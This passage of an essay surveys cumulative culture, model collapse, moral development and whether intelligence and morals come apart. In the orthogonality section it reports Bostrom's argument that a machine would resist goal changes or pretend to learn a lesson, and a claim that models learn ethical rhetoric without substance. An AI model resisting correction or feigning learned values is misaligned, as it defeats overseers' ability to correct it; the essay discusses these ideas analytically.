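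The results depended heavily on the expert's accuracy. If the expert was too accurate, agents relied on it and didn't learn to explore, so later generations had little to add. If it was too erratic, they never learned to make use of others. The best level of accuracy was higher for Goal Sequence, perhaps because an agent there had to find its predecessor and follow it before it could learn anything. Even the successful agents tended to do slightly worse on the last attempt or two, when they were mostly on their own. Rogers's model has the same tension between copying and exploring, but here the agents learned how much to copy.

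Part of the advantage came from starting again. A network that trains for a long time can get stuck in behaviour it learned early, and Cook and colleagues found that resetting its last two layers helped a lone learner too. Combining resets with inheritance worked best. A method such as continual backprop, which keeps a network able to learn, might therefore close some of the gap between lone learners and those that inherit. The researchers also picked the best performer for the next generation to watch, so the agents in these comparisons didn't have to work out whom to learn from.

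### Improvement without much thought

Accumulation can require much less ability than this. Dalmaijer (2022), in *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory*, simulated the homing pigeons whose routes improved when researchers kept replacing the experienced bird. His agents chose a direction by combining four tendencies: to head roughly for the goal, to stay near a companion, to follow remembered landmarks and to avoid sudden turns. They couldn't judge which route was better and didn't deliberately communicate.

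Some agents made 60 journeys alone, and others made them in fixed pairs. In a third group, a newcomer replaced the more experienced member of each pair every 12 journeys. Dalmaijer measured efficiency as the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled. At the settings most favourable to accumulation, efficiency in the third group rose by 0.092 per generation, while the other two groups hardly improved.

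The newcomer benefited by following an established route. The experienced agent benefited because the newcomer had no old route to stick to, so its errors were more likely to be towards the goal, and it drew its companion that way. When Dalmaijer removed either the attraction to companions or the memory for landmarks, the gains almost disappeared. When he removed the sense of direction instead, the routes were poor but still improved from one generation to the next.

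However, inheritance added very little when each group had the settings that suited it best. For a goal ten kilometres away, the third group's final routes would have averaged about 10.6 kilometres and the lone agents' 10.7. As in Miu and Morgan's simulation, the problem had a fixed best solution, and capable individuals got close to it unaided. This simulation therefore lacks the open-endedness that Morgan and Feldman see in human culture.

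### When models learn from models

Language models already learn from one another in a less organised way, because their pretraining data now includes text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the resulting danger model collapse. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their finding, rare events vanish from the models' output and their behaviour narrows.

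Chance alone can remove rare words when models learn from one another's text. Suppose a word makes up one in 30,000 of the words in a text. If a model writes a new text of 30,000 words with the same frequencies, there is a 37 per cent chance that the word won't appear. For a word twice as common, the chance is 14 per cent. If each later model learns only from the previous model's text and works by counting words, a lost word can never return. Common words survive, but more rare words can disappear with each generation.

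*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes three sources of error that build up in this way. The sample of text is limited, the network may be unable to represent the true pattern exactly, and training may not find the best approximation the network could represent.

Le measured the loss with simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The first model learned from part of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later model learned from its predecessor's output. After 12 generations, four-fifths of the rare words had disappeared, and the output included "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." A calculation based only on random sampling predicted the share of rare words that would survive in each generation to within three percentage points.

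Adding human text stopped the decline. With 10 per cent fresh text in each generation, about half the rare words survived, and with 50 per cent, 86 per cent did. Keeping all the earlier text, including the original, preserved every rare word. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) had already reported that collapse does not occur if generated data are added to real data instead of replacing them. Some loss can remain even when the decline stops. In Le's experiment, the models that kept all the earlier text still ended up about 1.3 times as bad as the first model at predicting human text, on a standard measure. *Context Collapse* also cites theoretical work in which a share of generated text as small as 0.1 per cent can stop a model from improving with more data.

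The process resembles the loss of skills through imperfect copying in Henrich's account of Tasmania. Adding fresh human text is like the arrival of the migrants who brought the kayak back to the Polar Inuit. But Henrich's learners all try to copy the most skilled person and lose the skills that are difficult, whereas a language model trained on its predecessor's output loses what is rare, which may be simple, such as the name of a small village.

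Choosing what to copy can make the loss worse. In another of Le's experiments, a pretrained network learned from only half of its predecessor's output. After ten generations, 57 per cent of the rare words survived if that half was chosen at random, but only 5 per cent survived if it was the half the predecessor rated most likely. Selecting the most likely output is similar to copying whatever most people do.

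A system can learn from its own output without harm. AlphaZero did so and kept improving, because its search and the rules of the game supplied information that its network lacked. Tests can provide similar help to a language model that writes programs. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports that a series of learners can settle on data with a stable structure, somewhat as later cohorts of Nicaraguan signers used separate signs for rolling and going down. That result comes from a mathematical model of very simple networks, so it may not apply to large ones.

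### Knowledge that goes out of date

An accurate copy can also be wrong because the original is out of date, as in Rogers's model. To test this, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained a small language model on sentences about where they lived. In each generation, 30 per cent of the text was up to date, and the previous generation's model wrote the rest.

When nobody moved house, models that inherited their predecessors' weights eventually gave the correct address for 65 per cent of people, compared with 55 per cent for models that learned only from current text. When 40 per cent of people moved in each generation, the models with inherited weights gave the correct address for only 28 per cent and an old address for another 21 per cent, while those that learned only from current text were still correct for 53 per cent. Passing on a trained network can therefore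 help when facts stay the same, as in mathematics, but hurt accuracy when they change.

People supply models with current text, but they may stop if asking a model is easier than finding things out themselves. Le applies Rogers's argument to this situation. If finding things out lowers everyone's payoff by 0.3, people rely on the model until it is right only 70 per cent of the time, and nobody gains from having it. If the reduction varies from 0 to 0.6 between people, those with a large reduction do gain, and the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.84. Le calculated these results but hasn't tested them on real users.

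### What people have learned from AlphaZero and AlphaGo

Knowledge can also pass from machines to people. Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, searched AlphaZero's neural network for chess ideas that human players didn't seem to use. They looked for patterns of activity that separated the lines of play it selected from those it rejected. They discarded patterns typical of human games and kept those that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions.

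They then gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas. The players first chose moves on their own, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions of the same kinds. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than they had at first. The study had no comparison group, so practice could explain some of the improvement, and nobody knows how much the ideas would help in a real game. Still, the results suggest that people can learn from a system that had never studied a human game, even when nobody can explain the ideas in words.

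Evidence from Go covers many more players, but the cause is less clear. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then improved after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Players also departed from earlier human games more often, and their novel moves tended to be better than novel moves had been before. A Go program judged the quality. Such programs are far stronger than people, but the measure favours people who play like them. Professionals could practise with these programs from about 2017, and the study can't distinguish improvement due to memorised moves from improvement due to a better understanding of the game.

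### Agents that share skills and notes

Language-model agents can pass on what they learn by writing it down, without any change to their weights. In 2025 Boyuan Zheng and colleagues introduced SkillWeaver, in which an agent explores a website, practises useful tasks and saves the methods that work as short programs. On a standard set of test websites, these programs raised the agent's success rate by about 32 per cent in relative terms. Weaker models that used programs written by a stronger one didn't need to rediscover the methods, and their success rates rose by up to 54 per cent. Programs are also easier to check than advice, because running them shows whether they work.

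Written notes can deteriorate too. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, also in 2025, described an agent that kept notes of advice for itself and rewrote all of them after each task. One rewrite cut the notes from more than 18,000 tokens to 122, and the agent's accuracy on a set of everyday software tasks fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had scored with no notes. The researchers got better results when the system added and edited short, separate entries instead. The agent was writing only for itself, but another agent that inherited the shortened notes would have had the same problem.

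Both studies measured gains on fixed sets of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger forecast about how AI might go from roughly human ability to surpassing large organisations of people. One of its four routes is coordination among many agents, which could divide a problem among specialists, trade services or follow a central plan. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which might remove the need for layers of management.

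The same DeepMind report compares the tools, proofs and papers that agents leave for later agents to human cultural evolution. It treats division of labour as a separate source of improvement, because specialists who work more efficiently free up resources for more specialists. Both are reasons to expect a group to improve, but the report gives no measurements showing that a group has surpassed human organisations this way. Genewein and colleagues say that the specialists in today's groups often differ only in their instructions, and that much of the gain comes from working in parallel. They consider it an open question whether a group of nearly identical models can benefit from diversity as human groups do.

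They also warn that improvement could stall if methods of judging results don't keep up. A group of agents that has gone beyond human science may have no quick way to tell which of its ideas are right. If such a group did succeed by storing and improving its own discoveries, its success would support step 1 of the dependence argument, even if the group had stopped learning from people long before.

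## The case that advanced minds would develop morals like ours

Step 5 of the dependence argument, that advanced minds would have morals like ours, doesn't have to rest on childhood. Smith bases his version on how intelligent life evolves. He was writing mainly about aliens, and his argument has four steps:

1. Sociality, reason and culture evolve as a package, so a creature that is advanced in one of them will almost always have the others.
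2. Such a creature descends from ancestors that lacked the package, and has both self-interested and social instincts.
3. Its reason lets it turn those instincts into general principles.
4. Its principles will treat any creature with the same three traits as valuable in itself, whether or not that creature is useful.

Smith uses "sociality" to mean the flexible kind, in which animals recognise one another and work out what others want, so ants don't count. He points out that good problem-solvers such as primates and crows tend to live in groups, and that dolphins' brains grew relative to their bodies around the time dolphins became social. He suggests that clever but apparently solitary animals, such as octopuses, may be partway to becoming social. He also argues that a reasoning loner would lose out to reasoners who could work together, and that a group able to preserve lucky discoveries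 would outcompete one that couldn't. He calls the conclusion tentative and expects exceptions to be rare. The competition argument works only if the loner has such rivals.

For the fourth step, Smith adapts an argument from Immanuel Kant, who looked for principles that every rational being must accept. Smith thinks we can never check our ethics against a moral truth independent of our minds. But he says that if every creature capable of ethics would accept a principle, that is as close to objectivity as we can get.

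This is a lot to conclude from the evidence. Kant wanted principles that no rational being could reject, whereas Smith offers a tendency in evolution. The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third. A mother may think her children matter because they are hers, not because they can reason, and a species might value its own members in the same way. It could state that preference as a general principle and apply it consistently without valuing any other species.

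Smith predicts that other minds would share our view of who has moral value, but not that they would be kind. Aliens could agree with us about the value of rational creatures and still enslave us. Smith notes that people have often mistreated other rational beings, as slave owners did, and says that ethics developed because of such misdeeds.

### Would older civilisations behave better?

*Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing* (Ćirković and Katić, 2022) offers a reason to expect good conduct as well. Earth-like planets are typically about 2 billion years older than Earth, so other civilisations have probably had much longer to destroy themselves. Ćirković and Katić think the survivors would tend to be those that learned to act on their moral judgements.

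An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a ruthless civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each century, and a moral one has a 0.1 per cent chance. After 100,000 years, 37 per cent of the moral civilisations would remain, but only about one in 23,000 of the ruthless ones. Even if ruthless civilisations had been a thousand times as common at the start, moral ones would by then outnumber them by more than eight to one.

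The same calculation would justify anything else that lowered the risk, including a world government that tolerated no dissent. A civilisation can also avoid nuclear war at home without caring about strangers on another planet.

### Shared child care and concern for others

A rabbi asked Smith why he based moral value on reason instead of love. Smith replied that love matters morally only in a being that understands others well enough to act on it. Research on child care suggests that understanding others isn't enough either, because some intelligent animals do little to help one another.

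The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's influential 2009 book *Mothers and Others* traces human concern for others to shared care of babies. A chimpanzee mother keeps her newborn to herself and raises it largely alone. In human foraging societies, grandmothers, fathers, siblings and others help hold and feed a baby. Hrdy argues that once our ancestors began sharing care, babies did better if they could read several people's moods and win their attention. Natural selection therefore favoured an interest in what others think and feel, long before our ancestors had modern-sized brains. Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik have also argued that shared care helped produce distinctively human thinking.

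Shared care also requires helpers to look for chances to feed a youngster without waiting for it to beg. *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) tested whether species that share more of the care of their young are also more helpful in general. The study covered 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich.

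The researchers put food on a board outside an enclosure. Pulling a handle brought the board within reach, but the food was too far from the handle for the animal pulling to take it, and the board slid away when the handle was released. An animal could therefore feed others but not itself. Each group had five sessions with food and five without. The researchers counted how often food reached another member of the group in the last two food sessions, when the animals had had plenty of time to learn that pulling got them no food. They left out animals that pulled just as often when there was no food.

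In their last regular session, the lion tamarins, small monkeys that share child care, passed food on in 99 per cent of trials. The lion-tailed macaques never did so in their last two sessions. Across species, how much care infants received from individuals other than their mothers predicted helpfulness better than tolerance, cooperative hunting or any kind of social bond. Pair bonding was the next best explanation, but on the team's statistical measure the odds in favour of shared care were about 3,000 to one. The children fitted the same pattern as the other primates.

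Brain size is especially relevant to step 5. Among the non-human primates, species with larger brains were slightly less helpful, if anything, though this effect disappeared once Burkart and colleagues controlled for shared care. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence alone produces concern for others.

However, the sample is small, and the monkeys that share infant care the most all belong to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. The team tested only one group of most species, with only one kind of test. Zurich kindergartens teach children to share, so the children's results reflect their culture as well as their ancestry.

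Burkart and colleagues think that shared care added a motivation to help others to the intelligence our ancestors already had as apes, and that the combination led to language, teaching and cumulative culture. If so, human technology and human morals have a common origin, which must be true for the dependence argument to work. But marmosets are also helpful and have not developed technology, and nobody knows whether another species could develop it without being helpful. Burkart and colleagues also suggest that our ancestors extended their concern to all members of their own group, which is still much narrower than concern for every rational being.

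### How children come to judge right and wrong

Moral judgement takes more than a tendency to help. Developmental psychologists have proposed several accounts of how children acquire it, which differ on how much comes from being cared for and how much from dealing with equals.

In 1932 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described how boys played marbles. Younger boys treated the rules as sacred and unchangeable, while older ones thought the players could change them by agreement. He also asked children who was naughtier, a boy who broke fifteen cups by accident or one who broke a single cup while trying to steal jam. Younger children often blamed the boy who broke more cups, and older children often blamed the one trying to steal. Piaget thought obedience came from respect for parents, but that children learned fairness mainly by cooperating with one another. He thought too much adult authority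 could hold back their sense of fairness.

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended this work with dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their answers. He identified three levels, each with two stages, to which *EMNLP* (2025), a paper on language models in the role of teachers, attaches approximate ages:

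- Up to about 9, children reason from punishment (stage 1) and then from what they can get in return (stage 2).
- From about 9 to 15, they appeal to what others expect of a good person (stage 3) and then to law and social order (stage 4).
- From about 15, they may appeal to a social contract that protects people's rights (stage 5) or to universal principles (stage 6).

Many adults never reach the third level, and Kohlberg found so few clear examples of stage 6 that he eventually stopped scoring it. He believed that people advance when they have to see a problem from someone else's position, which parents, friends, schools and workplaces can all encourage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* also covers the psychologist Carol Gilligan's objection that his stages neglect care, favouring abstract justice over responsibility to particular people.

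Kohlberg thought the stages were the same everywhere. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found reasoning from the first two levels almost everywhere, but little or none from the third in traditional village societies. So even among humans, the principles that Smith expects to find throughout the universe may depend on a particular kind of society.

Elliot Turiel, who had worked with Kohlberg, found that young children distinguish between moral rules and conventions, a distinction missing from Kohlberg's stages. Even at four, most say that hitting another child would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with the teacher's permission. Turiel thinks children work this out partly from consequences, since a child who is hit cries, whereas wearing pyjamas hurts nobody. When he and Larry Nucci observed preschools in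 1978, both children and adults responded when one child harmed another, but nearly all responses to breaches of convention came from adults.

On this account, a child could learn that harm is wrong largely from other children, though she would need adults to teach her the local customs. But people differ on where morals end and customs begin. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dead dog. Many participants, especially poorer ones, thought such acts were wrong everywhere. This leaves a rule against unprovoked harm as the best candidate for a moral that other minds would share.

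Tomasello, who helped introduce the term "cumulative culture", traces sympathy to the care of offspring and fairness to working with partners. In his account, our ancestors came to depend on hunting and gathering together, so each had reason to care whether a partner was well fed. Partners could also swap roles, which taught them that the same standards applied to both. Larger groups later turned those standards into norms for everyone.

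A 2011 experiment by Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues supports part of this. One child in each pair got three toys and the other got one. Three-year-olds were more likely to even out the shares if the pair had worked together to get the toys than if the toys were already there when they arrived. Working together made no such difference to chimpanzees.

These accounts weaken step 4 of the dependence argument, the claim that dependent learning produces moral development. Being cared for may give a child sympathy and respect for rules, but Piaget and Tomasello trace fairness to cooperation between partners of similar standing. A child raised lovingly but apart from other children could miss much of what she needs to become fair.

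### Raising a machine

Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj applied these ideas to AI at a workshop of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. They combined Kohlberg's emphasis on justice with Gilligan's on care in a sequence of stages for learning machines, which Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, reproduce:

- A pre-ethical machine shows empathy only erratically and has no consistent regard for others.
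- At the conventional stage it understands fairness and the Golden Rule, but its empathy is most reliable towards those who resemble it.
- At the mature stage it uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar beings and to decide when empathy is a bad guide.
- At the enlightened stage it has compassion for all sentient beings, doubts its own moral intuitions and watches itself for lapses.

Goertzel and Pitt think moral teaching has to suit the machine's stage of development. A machine that hasn't learned to share with its peers, they argue, would gain little from lectures on justice. They want it to see its teachers follow their own principles, and to make moral decisions itself, with the teachers rewarding or reproaching it and explaining why. They planned to try this with game characters taught by human players. Bugaj and Goertzel had earlier asked, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications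 for Human-AGI Interaction*, how people could also treat such a machine ethically while teaching it.

But Goertzel and Pitt don't expect an upbringing to be enough. They trace human empathy to an infant's physical contact with its parents, which a machine lacks. They therefore recommend giving the machine an explicit hierarchy of goals instead of copying human motivation, but they say that nothing can guarantee the result.

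More recent proposals concern language models. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) object to training a model on a jumble of human text and only then trying to give it good values. They would rewrite the pretraining text so that a single "I" experiences everything in it. Instead of receiving only the text of *Moby-Dick*, the model would read about someone sitting down to read it. A grandfather might teach the "I" about forestry and kindness in the same conversation. The material would also be ordered, for example from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to dilemmas in medicine or law.

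Aydin and colleagues hope this would make a model's values hard to separate from its skills, but they report no experiments. They suggest having existing models rewrite the text, which could pass mistakes in those models' values to the new one. The model would also be predicting only a story about a grandfather. It would not need him for food or protection, and he would not need its help, so the training would involve neither the care nor the interdependence that Tomasello describes. *Formal Raising* (2026) builds on the proposal and argues that a developmental approach need not imitate childhood literally. It also notes, as Turing anticipated, that a teacher may not understand what is going on inside the pupil.

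This matters when researchers try to measure a machine's moral development. *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth* (2025) reports that further training brought a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to stage 6, the highest on Kohlberg's scale, which hardly any people reach. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that models may score this high because of the answers developers reward. Developers reward answers that raters find ethical, and raters tend to favor appeals to human rights or universal principles, so models can learn the rhetoric of the highest stages "without the substance". Kohlberg's test is especially vulnerable to this because it scores the reasons people give, and language models are trained on many examples of such reasons.

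These proposals give little support to step 5. If advanced minds developed morals like ours regardless of their origin, nobody would need to design a special upbringing to give them those morals.

### A mind without social ancestors

Smith mentions machines only in a footnote, where he writes that truly intelligent ones would probably have all three traits and be "morally equal to humans". That moral status wouldn't mean that they would value us, because the second step of his argument concerns creatures that evolved from less social ancestors and have social instincts. A machine has no such ancestors. If its training rewarded only winning at Go, it would have no social instincts for reason to turn into principles. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, would expect greater intelligence only to make it better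 at Go.

Smith could reply that even a selfish machine has to deal with others, and he notes that game theory applies to anything that does. Suppose two machines meet repeatedly, with a 90 per cent chance of another meeting after each one. Each gains 3 per meeting if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a machine that cheats a cooperative partner gains 5. If its partner cooperates until cheated and never afterwards, a machine that always cooperates gains 30 in total on average, and one that always cheats gains only 14. So even a machine with no sympathy would do better to cooperate.

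But this works only because the partner can retaliate. If the partner had no choice but to go on cooperating, cheating every time would bring 50. In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to retaliate. He concluded that compassion would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. A machine far more powerful than people would have the same advantage over us, and without social instincts it would lack the compassion too. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a community of machines with similar ethics could correct any member that went wrong, but they conceded that this would fail if one machine suddenly became much more powerful than the rest.

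Even a machine that accepted Smith's principle might not be safe for humans. When interests conflict, the principle gives precedence to creatures that have the three traits. Smith says humans and advanced aliens would be equals, so the principle doesn't favour one's own species. But creatures with only some of the capacity, such as dogs, rank lower. He thinks it would be wrong to kill a dog for sport, but that it might even be a duty to kill one if that would significantly advance science.

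The outcome then depends on where the machine draws the line. Smith puts humans above it because they can reflect on ethics and produce science, and half-jokingly suggests building a radio telescope as the test. But reason and culture come in degrees. A machine that could do in an afternoon what takes human science a century might draw the line at its own level, as Smith draws it at ours, and place humans below it with dogs.

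## The case that intelligence and morals can come apart

Smith expects advanced minds to respect other reasoning creatures because their ancestors were social animals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) accepts that ancestry would probably shape an alien's motives. A member of an intelligent social species might be loyal to its group and resent those who take without giving. But he argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of this, and that its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on one Philippine island.

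### Goals and the skill to reach them

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, with a possible mind at nearly every point. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that badly wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

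If AlphaGo Zero's designers had rewarded losing instead of winning, the same search and training would have produced a program that was good at losing. Stuart Armstrong makes the general argument in *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The formula works with any reward. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so Armstrong also argues that agents with almost any goal are physically possible. He says that people who could build a human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or through other machines.

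Some philosophers object that a mind can't learn everything and stay indifferent to morality, because anyone who fully grasps that an act is wrong will want to avoid it. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that if they are right, a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty.

Bostrom answers first with Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, moral knowledge alone would not change what an agent does. The thesis could still hold if he was wrong, since an agent might have some other desire that outweighs its moral beliefs, or might lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral truths. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning.

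These answers partly depend on the narrow meaning of "intelligence". They leave open whether a mind could do advanced science without being able to grasp moral truths, if there are any. Nobody has shown that it couldn't. People also often fail to act on moral beliefs they already hold, which Rakić and Katić (2025) call the "comprehension-motivation gap" in *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*. They take seriously the possibility of minds that are cleverer than ours and morally worse.

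The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that any particular goal is easy to build in. It also doesn't imply that a given training method is equally likely to produce every goal. The thesis therefore contradicts step 5 of the dependence argument only if that step covers every possible advanced mind, rather than just the minds that evolution or engineers are likely to produce.

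Bostrom also thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi than one with human values. He wrote this before developers began training large models on human text, and the claim is much less obvious now.

He also argues that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things along the way, including survival, resources and protection from having their goals changed. Wanting that protection could make a machine hard to educate. A machine that cared only about calculating pi would calculate fewer digits if a teacher made it care about people, so it would have a reason to resist the lesson or pretend to have learned it.

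### Kindness and what responds to it

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses an analogy to explain why a good upbringing might have no effect on a machine. In a television episode, a spaceship's crew captures an enemy ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain takes the lever that controls this ability back to his own ship and uses it there. In reality, a lever does nothing without the machinery it was attached to.

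Yudkowsky thinks parental kindness shapes a child only because the child's evolved brain responds to it. People notice the kindness because it varies between families, and they overlook the brain because nearly every child has a similar one. He compares this to an animal that grows thick fur in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but the animal needs genes for sensing cold as well as genes for growing fur. Similarly, a creature that becomes kind when others treat it kindly needs more built-in structure than one that is kind regardless. Humans probably evolved to return kindness because doing so was an advantage among people who met repeatedly. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would still want only that, however lovingly it was raised.

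In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her like a human child for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests but never spoke, while Donald began to imitate her food barks.

Wolves allow a better comparison, because researchers can raise dogs in the same way. In 2005 József Topál and colleagues reported on hand-raised dogs and wolves at 16 weeks, using a test adapted from one for human infants. The dogs treated their owner differently from a stranger, but the wolves did not. In 2022, however, Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues found that hand-raised wolves did show attachment at 23 weeks to the person who had raised them. So the same care can affect species differently, but the difference between wolves and dogs may be smaller than it first seemed. On Churchland's account, attachment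 is also only the beginning of morality.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker where he imagines programmers writing each of a machine's emotional responses line by line. Developers now train systems, and training can produce responses that nobody wrote. Bhoopchand and colleagues, for example, trained agents that learned to follow an expert. But the agents learned this because following earned them points, in a world built to make it useful. A machine would need a comparable reason to respond to kindness.

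### Social drives as rewards

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to work out what supplies that reason in people. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two systems. The cortex and several other areas start with almost no knowledge and learn from experience. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few other areas contain innate drives, which act as the reward in reinforcement learning. These drives make food rewarding to a hungry person and pain unpleasant, and some concern other people. Adam Marblestone similarly suggests in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain.

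Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, describes four kinds of social reward. They depend on whether a person sees someone as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that someone is thinking about the person in return:

| | Friend, or someone admired | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about me | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer |
| Thinking about me | Approval: I want them to like me and think well of me | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

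He hypothesizes that one small circuit produces all four, but his broader argument depends only on there being some innate reward for treating others well.

The argument is that a learned desire lasts only while it keeps predicting a reward. Sutton's learning rule can illustrate this. Suppose teachers give a machine a reward of 1 whenever it shares, until it values sharing at 1. The machine then leaves its teachers, and sharing no longer brings a reward. If the step size is 0.1 and no later rewards follow, each act of sharing reduces that value by a tenth, so after 20 acts it is about 0.12. If the machine also had an innate reward of 0.5 for making someone happy, the value would settle at about 0.5 instead of zero.

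Byrnes therefore argues in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that a machine needs suitable social instincts as well as suitable experience. As a first approximation, he expects a machine that never stops learning to end up with whatever behaviour suits its rewards and surroundings, however it was brought up. He qualifies this by noting that people from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and that a machine might do something irreversible, or rewrite itself, before its early lessons faded. The argument applies less directly to today's language models, whose weights normally stay fixed after training.

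Byrnes thinks that raising a machine with the right instincts in a loving family would probably work, though it might be too slow. If the machine could go through 20 years of experience in a week, thousands of hours of conversation with people would take up most of its training time. He suggests it might learn much of what it needs by watching sped-up videos.

Instincts like ours wouldn't guarantee good behaviour either. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, but people can stop the unpleasantness by looking away. Byrnes adds that they can come to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person, or actually fine. Even strong sympathy could lead someone to drug unhappy people against their will, and he thinks the desire for approval is the main thing preventing this. He would like engineers to leave out drives such as schadenfreude, but expects side effects that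 nobody yet understands well.

The choice of rewards is especially important for experiential AI, because it might have neither social instincts nor much human text to learn from. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes reads Silver and Sutton as claiming to know, at least in outline, how to make such systems obey people or care about them, and he strongly disagrees.

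### Knowing right from wrong without caring

If Byrnes is right, a person with weak social drives could grow up in an ordinary culture and learn its rules without caring about them. Psychopathy seems to be an example. Psychopaths tend to be callous and manipulative, with shallow emotions and a history of antisocial behaviour. Yet they learn the language and customs around them, and scores on the standard checklist for psychopathy correlate only weakly with intelligence.

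The psychologist James Blair had a theory much like Byrnes's account of sympathy. Many animals break off an attack when their opponent signals submission. Blair proposed that signs of distress have a similar effect on people, so a child who makes others cry comes to feel bad about the acts that caused it. A child without this response would have no reason to see hitting as different from talking in class, since adults forbid both. Blair predicted that psychopaths would miss the distinction between moral rules and conventions that Turiel had found young children make.

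In 1995 he tested ten psychopaths and ten other patients from British high-security hospitals. He told them short stories about children who broke moral rules (by hitting someone, for instance) or conventions (by walking out of class, for instance), and asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. The other patients distinguished between the two kinds of rule, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to say that an act was wrong because it hurt the victim.

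But they treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs. Blair had predicted the opposite mistake, that they would treat moral wrongs such as hitting as mere breaches of convention. To explain the result, Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, perhaps in the hope of release.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive in a 2012 study of 109 prison inmates. They gave the inmates a list of acts, told them that people considered exactly half of the acts wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which half, so the inmates could not call everything wrong. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse, though some parts of the psychopathy checklist did predict accuracy. A 2010 study by Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopaths judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. When Julia Marshall and colleagues combined the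 available studies in 2018, they found only a weak link between psychopathy and poor moral judgement.

Later studies failed to replicate Blair's main finding, which strengthens the case that a mind can be intelligent without being moral. If people without concern for others couldn't recognise moral wrongs, a machine that recognised them reliably would probably have some concern for others. The later studies suggest that people can learn to recognise moral wrongs without caring much about them. However, these tests measure simple judgements, and psychopathy is a matter of degree.

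Psychopaths also live among people who care about others. They can benefit from a culture that other people sustain through honesty and teaching, but that doesn't show that a population of psychopaths could have built one. So this evidence counts against the idea that learning a culture makes an individual moral, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that a species needs some concern for others to accumulate knowledge.

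Both genes and upbringing affect how callous children are. From a 2005 study of seven-year-old twins, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated that genes explained about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest, and that growing up in the same family explained almost none of it. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues found that adopted toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more likely to be callous, but less so if their adoptive mothers often praised and encouraged them. This is close to Byrnes's view that experience shapes what the innate drives provide.

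### The norms that cultures pass on

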